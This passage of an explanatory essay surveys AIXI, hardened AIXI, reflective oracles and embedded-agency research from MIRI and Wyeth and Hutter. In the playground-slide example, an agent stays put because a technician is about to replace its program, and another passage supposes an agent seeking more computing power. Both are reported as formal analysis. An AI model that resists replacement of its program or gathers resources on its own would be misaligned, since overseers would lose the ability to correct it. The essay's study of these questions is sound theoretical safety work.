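$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hardened}}}_{\mu} \;=\; V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

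where V is expected reward. On the left, hardened AIXI acts in μ while *f* corrupts its actions. On the right, ordinary AIXI acts in μ_f with no corruption. The two earn the same because hardened AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts. After any given percepts it chooses what ordinary AIXI would choose in μ_f, and the same choices then produce the same percepts with the same probabilities.

Suppose the robot in the radioactive room gets a reward of 1 for carrying a load of waste out and 0.5 for sweeping the corridor instead. Radiation makes it drop the load on 60% of its visits, for a reward of 0. Ordinary AIXI, which has a record of the actions the robot performed, learns that carrying the load earns 1 and dropping it earns 0. It plans to carry the load, so it values the room at 1 and keeps going in, even though its average reward is only 0.4. Hardened AIXI works out that it chose to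 carry the load every time and got nothing on 60% of the visits. It therefore values the room at 0.4 and sweeps the corridor, as ordinary AIXI would if the robot dropped the loads because they were slippery.

The theorem alone does not protect the robot from the anvil, because AIXI could make a fatal mistake in μ_f before learning what *f* is. Wyeth therefore assumes that engineers first tamper with the hardware in harmless ways while AIXI also learns about the physics of the outside world. Xia proposes much the same training in Bensinger's dialogue, with a magnet on a fuse that slows the robot's arm. Hardened AIXI could learn from this training that ordinary physics explains the interference. It would then expect a falling anvil to cause permanent interference, possibly with zero reward forever, and would strongly prefer to avoid one. The theorem requires the corruption to be computable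 and to affect only actions, so it does not cover damage to the stored percepts from which hardened AIXI reconstructs its choices.

The argument also assumes nearly ideal computation. A real machine could only approximate the choices AIXI would make, and its approximations would change as it gained computing power. It might then mistake its own earlier errors for corruption. Wyeth thinks this could lead it to seek more computing power to reduce corruption, but he has not been able to prove it.

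Even with ideal computation, hardened AIXI cannot believe that its choices depend on its hardware. It learns only that physical events can interfere with carrying out those choices. Wyeth suspects that the agent may be unable to infer its place in the universe just from seeing that computers exist, but he could not think of a case where this would matter in practice.

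## How did the critique feed into "embedded agency", and can AIXI be rebuilt to meet it?

Soares wanted to study agents whose programs are part of the world, and he already had a model in mind when he wrote the post. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had published "space-time embedded intelligence" in 2012, and Soares and Fallenstein had since written about a variant of it. Wyeth and Hutter describe several versions of the model, which place the agent at different depths inside the computation that produces its universe. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. It has no private work tape, so whatever changes the other bits can also change the agent.

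Such a model can express self-modification, which AIXI's equation cannot. But it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. The separation between agent and environment that Soares objected to also let Hutter prove theorems about AIXI. Anyone who gives up that separation needs another way to define what counts as the agent's choice and when that choice is good.

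### Alexei and Emmy

In his 2015 report on realistic world-models, Soares restated the complaint as two unsolved problems. Solomonoff had formalised the task of predicting a stream of data, but Soares wanted a version in which the agent uses its data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. Hutter had formalised the task of earning reward from an environment, and Soares wanted a version in which the agent pursues complex goals in a universe it is part of.

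Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed realistic world-models in a research agenda that also included decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to put probabilities on mathematical facts one has not yet worked out) and Vingean reflection (how to trust an agent smarter than oneself). Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gave the field its name, returns to all of these topics. It introduces two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is the familiar video-game player, who is outside the game and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and her choice is itself a fact about it.

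AIXI is their model of Alexei. They call it "a bit of a foil", but also an inspiration, because they feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide what is missing into four overlapping areas:

- Decision theory is about what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself part of the world.
- Embedded world-models are about how an agent can model a world that is bigger than the agent and includes it.
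- Robust delegation is about how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or improve itself, without losing its original goals.
- Subsystem alignment is about how an agent can avoid creating parts of itself that work towards different goals.

The self-modification that concerned Soares belongs mostly to robust delegation, although his games also depend on the lack of clean input and output channels.

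"Embedded Agency" gives an example of a problem that the Cartesian assumption prevents. An agent that knows its own source code can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more. Suppose it proves "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It then takes the $5, which makes both parts of the statement true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it. AIXI doesn't have this problem because its actions come from outside every hypothesis, so it can always evaluate what would follow from a different action.

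Some links in this history are documented. Soares named Orseau and Ring's model in his post, and his 2015 report reused the heating game. Wyeth took the game from that report, took a picture of AIXI outside its world from Demski and Garrabrant, and treated the two works as one MIRI position. Meulemans and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant for the idea of embedded agency.

How much *Embedded Agency* owes to the 2014 post in particular has to be inferred. The two works come from the same institute and make similar arguments. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of one part of the survey, objects to AIXI because embedded agents have to solve several problems that differ from AIXI's, not because nobody can run it. Approximating AIXI's solution is therefore not enough. Soares had ended his post with much the same point. But Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness failures cites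 neither the post nor *Embedded Agency*. It does cite other MIRI work, including an attempt to rebuild AIXI that Soares co-authored.

### A class that contains its own agents

AIXI is uncomputable, so it lies outside its own class of computable environments. When two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, so neither agent's class contains its true environment. The theorem that AIXI's predictions approach the truth then no longer applies, because it requires the agent to give the true environment nonzero probability, a condition called a grain of truth.

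Adding the other player to the class does not fix this, because a larger class changes the first agent's beliefs and may change its policy. The new policy may be missing from the second agent's class, and enlarging that class may change the second agent's policy in turn. A solution needs a class that already contains the best agents defined over it.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor found one by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than one half?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask this question about itself and then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering yes at random half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly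 one half, the borderline case in which the oracle may give either answer.

Their agent, reflective AIXI, considers every environment that a program with access to this oracle can produce. It can also use the oracle to compute its own choices, choosing at random when two actions are equally good. Environments that contain other reflective AIXIs are therefore among those it considers, and it can learn to predict them.

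Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Later work found a reflective oracle that an ordinary computer can approximate ever more closely, though it cannot determine how close its approximation is. In this respect, reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than anyone has shown the original AIXI to be.

Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it gains nothing from faster hardware or a more efficient program. Wyeth makes a similar point about AIXI in general, which would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how Reflective AIXI would handle recursive self-improvement. A grain of truth does not help with HeatingUp, because that problem depends on thinking having a downside. Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still treats itself as separate from its environment and its own actions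 as coming from outside that environment.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A simpler repair is to stop treating actions specially. An agent could apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, with actions and percepts in one sequence, and so treat its own behaviour as something to explain. Wyeth thought years ago that this had solved the problem. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, which is why they studied reflective AIXI, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail until Wyeth and Hutter did in 2025. They call the agent joint AIXI.

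In Wyeth and Hutter's very simple test case, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same bit as the percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever the actions are. For joint AIXI, they adapt an earlier theorem to show that an adversary can choose an uncomputable sequence of actions for which the predictor never converges on the rule. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts falls towards zero. This happens because the predictor weights programs by how well they predict both actions and percepts, so a program that predicts the percepts perfectly can still lose weight to others if it predicts the actions badly.

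They also found a partial fix called normalising, which compensates for the probability that goes missing when programs loop forever. Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct next percept and 0.05 to the wrong one, leaving 0.35 missing. Normalising divides both numbers by their sum, 0.65, which raises the correct percept to about 0.92. With this change, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions.

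Together, the two theorems imply that the predictor fails because it keeps reserving probability for no percept at all. If it kept predicting the wrong percept instead, normalising would not be enough to restore learning. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to its imminent death.

It is still unknown whether the fix extends to stochastic environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever fail this way on its own. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the predictor can fail when an adversary chooses the actions, but a working agent chooses its own, and these may never form a harmful sequence.

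### Agents that doubt themselves

An agent that predicts its own actions can also use those predictions to plan. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced in 2023, keeps separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy. It searches for the best current action, using its predictions of itself for its later actions. Wyeth combined this way of planning with joint prediction and a reflective oracle, and called the result self-reflective AIXI.

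In the playground slide example, AIXI still values climbing at 0.84 when a technician is about to replace its program, but climbing is then worth only 0.2 and staying at the bottom is worth 0.6. An agent that has learned to expect the technician will stay at the bottom. Self-reflective AIXI can learn to expect such interference, including radiation that sometimes changes its actions, without the special adjustment that hardened AIXI needs.

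But suppose there is no technician, and the agent merely suspects, with a probability of one half, that it will press *stay* at the top whatever it sees there. Climbing is worth 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is less than 0.6, so the agent stays at the bottom and never finds out that it would have chosen well. Wyeth gives an example, which he credits to someone called Diffractor, of a strong swimmer who will not jump into the water for fear of deciding to drown. AIXI avoids this kind of doubt because it assumes that it will go on maximising, so Wyeth sees a trade-off between trusting oneself and being able to learn that one's actions can go wrong.

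Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will behave close to optimally if it has enough self-trust, meaning that it is nearly certain it will keep following its own decision rule. He has since marked this theorem as "currently broken". The proof assumes correct values for actions the agent does not expect to take, but the agent may undervalue them. He thinks the result might hold with a special kind of oracle, but does not believe it is true as stated.

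Meulemans and colleagues proved a related negative result in November 2025. Catt and his co-authors had shown that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI under a certain condition, which they expected to hold in all but exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues constructed a counterexample with a Solomonoff prior. For an unlucky choice of universal machine, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best policy, even when its hypothesis class contains the truth.

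### When a copy is evidence

Meulemans and colleagues propose agents with beliefs about whole "universes", each a single program that outputs the agent's actions as well as its percepts. After each step, the agent discards or downgrades universes that do not fit what it saw or what it did. Its own actions therefore become evidence about the rest of the world.

This matters most when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's move as independent of its own will always defect, because defecting gives it exactly 1 more point whatever probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. An embedded agent may believe the other player runs the same program and will make the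 same move with probability 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the embedded agent cooperates.

The agent does not need to be told about copies, because the Solomonoff prior favours universes whose inhabitants have something in common. A program for a universe with two identical players has to describe the player only once, so it is shorter than a program for two equally complex but unrelated players. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment are always linked, whatever universal machine defines the prior.

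Their other main results concern learning. They use a reflective oracle to construct embedded versions of AIXI, each of which belongs to its own hypothesis class. Such an agent's predictions of itself and of others approach the truth. A group of these agents with unlimited planning horizons eventually reaches a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs.

That last phrase allows for some bad outcomes. An agent that believes departing from its habits would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe will never depart from them, and so never test the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make it look best. This resembles Leike and Hutter's finding that a bad prior can ruin ordinary AIXI. Embedding the agent may make the problem worse, because the agent now treats an action as evidence about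 its universe as well as a possible cause of harm.

The cooperative result also depends on a disputed principle in decision theory, that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an action, so it recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause its copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues answer that causal reasoning suits an agent acting on the world from outside, whereas an embedded agent's decision is itself an event within the universe. A causal decision theorist could accept all their theorems and still defect, because the theorems show only what follows from treating choices as evidence.

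They do offer a way around the $5 and $10 problem. An agent that is unsure which program it is running gives every possible action some probability, so it can consider an action without contradicting anything it knows. Wyeth's agent has the same protection, though he wonders what happens when it reads its own source code and some of those probabilities come very close to zero.

Self-modification and limited computing power remain unsolved problems. Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification, where an embedded agent changes its own decision algorithm or goals, as an open challenge. Their agents are uncomputable, and the researchers expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth. The agents must also all consult the same oracle, whose answers are fixed in advance so that everyone's predictions agree, but real agents that meet as strangers have no such oracle.

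### Start from AIXI, or start again?

Soares thought it was backwards to study self-modification by repairing AIXI when models made for that purpose already existed. The later work supports him in part. Researchers have built versions of AIXI that are in their own hypothesis class and can predict themselves, but none of these versions shows how an agent should rewrite its own program. The work has still produced theorems about prediction and cooperation.

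Wyeth accepts part of the criticism. He no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power, although studying approximations of AIXI might. But he thinks MIRI set a very high bar, because a complete theory of embedded agency would amount to a theory of designing superintelligence. He prefers to separate problems caused by limited computing power from those that are not, such as an environment that corrupts an agent's actions. For the second kind, he prefers to work with AIXI, which many other approaches take as their starting point.

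Wyeth's second argument, in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, is about how AI has developed. He says that pretrained neural networks are close to the opaque predictive models that AIXI theory assumes, and that self-improvement has so far looked more like faster software engineering than like a program rewriting itself. He admits that the match is imperfect, since reinforcement learning trains a network to act without exposing any explicit planning. This argument bears on which problems are urgent, but it does not show that AIXI can represent the kind of agent Soares had in mind.

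AIXI Labs, a safety group that includes Wyeth, launched in July 2026 to pursue this approach. It studies risks and safety measures in variants of AIXI and aims to apply the results to agents based on language models. The group believes that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but says this claim needs a more rigorous basis. A commenter on the launch announcement saw little reason to believe the claim holds for real systems. The commenter argued that AIXI treats reward as the thing to maximise, whereas developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want and choose training methods that make the signal work.

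The announcement also lists questions the group has not settled, starting with how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.
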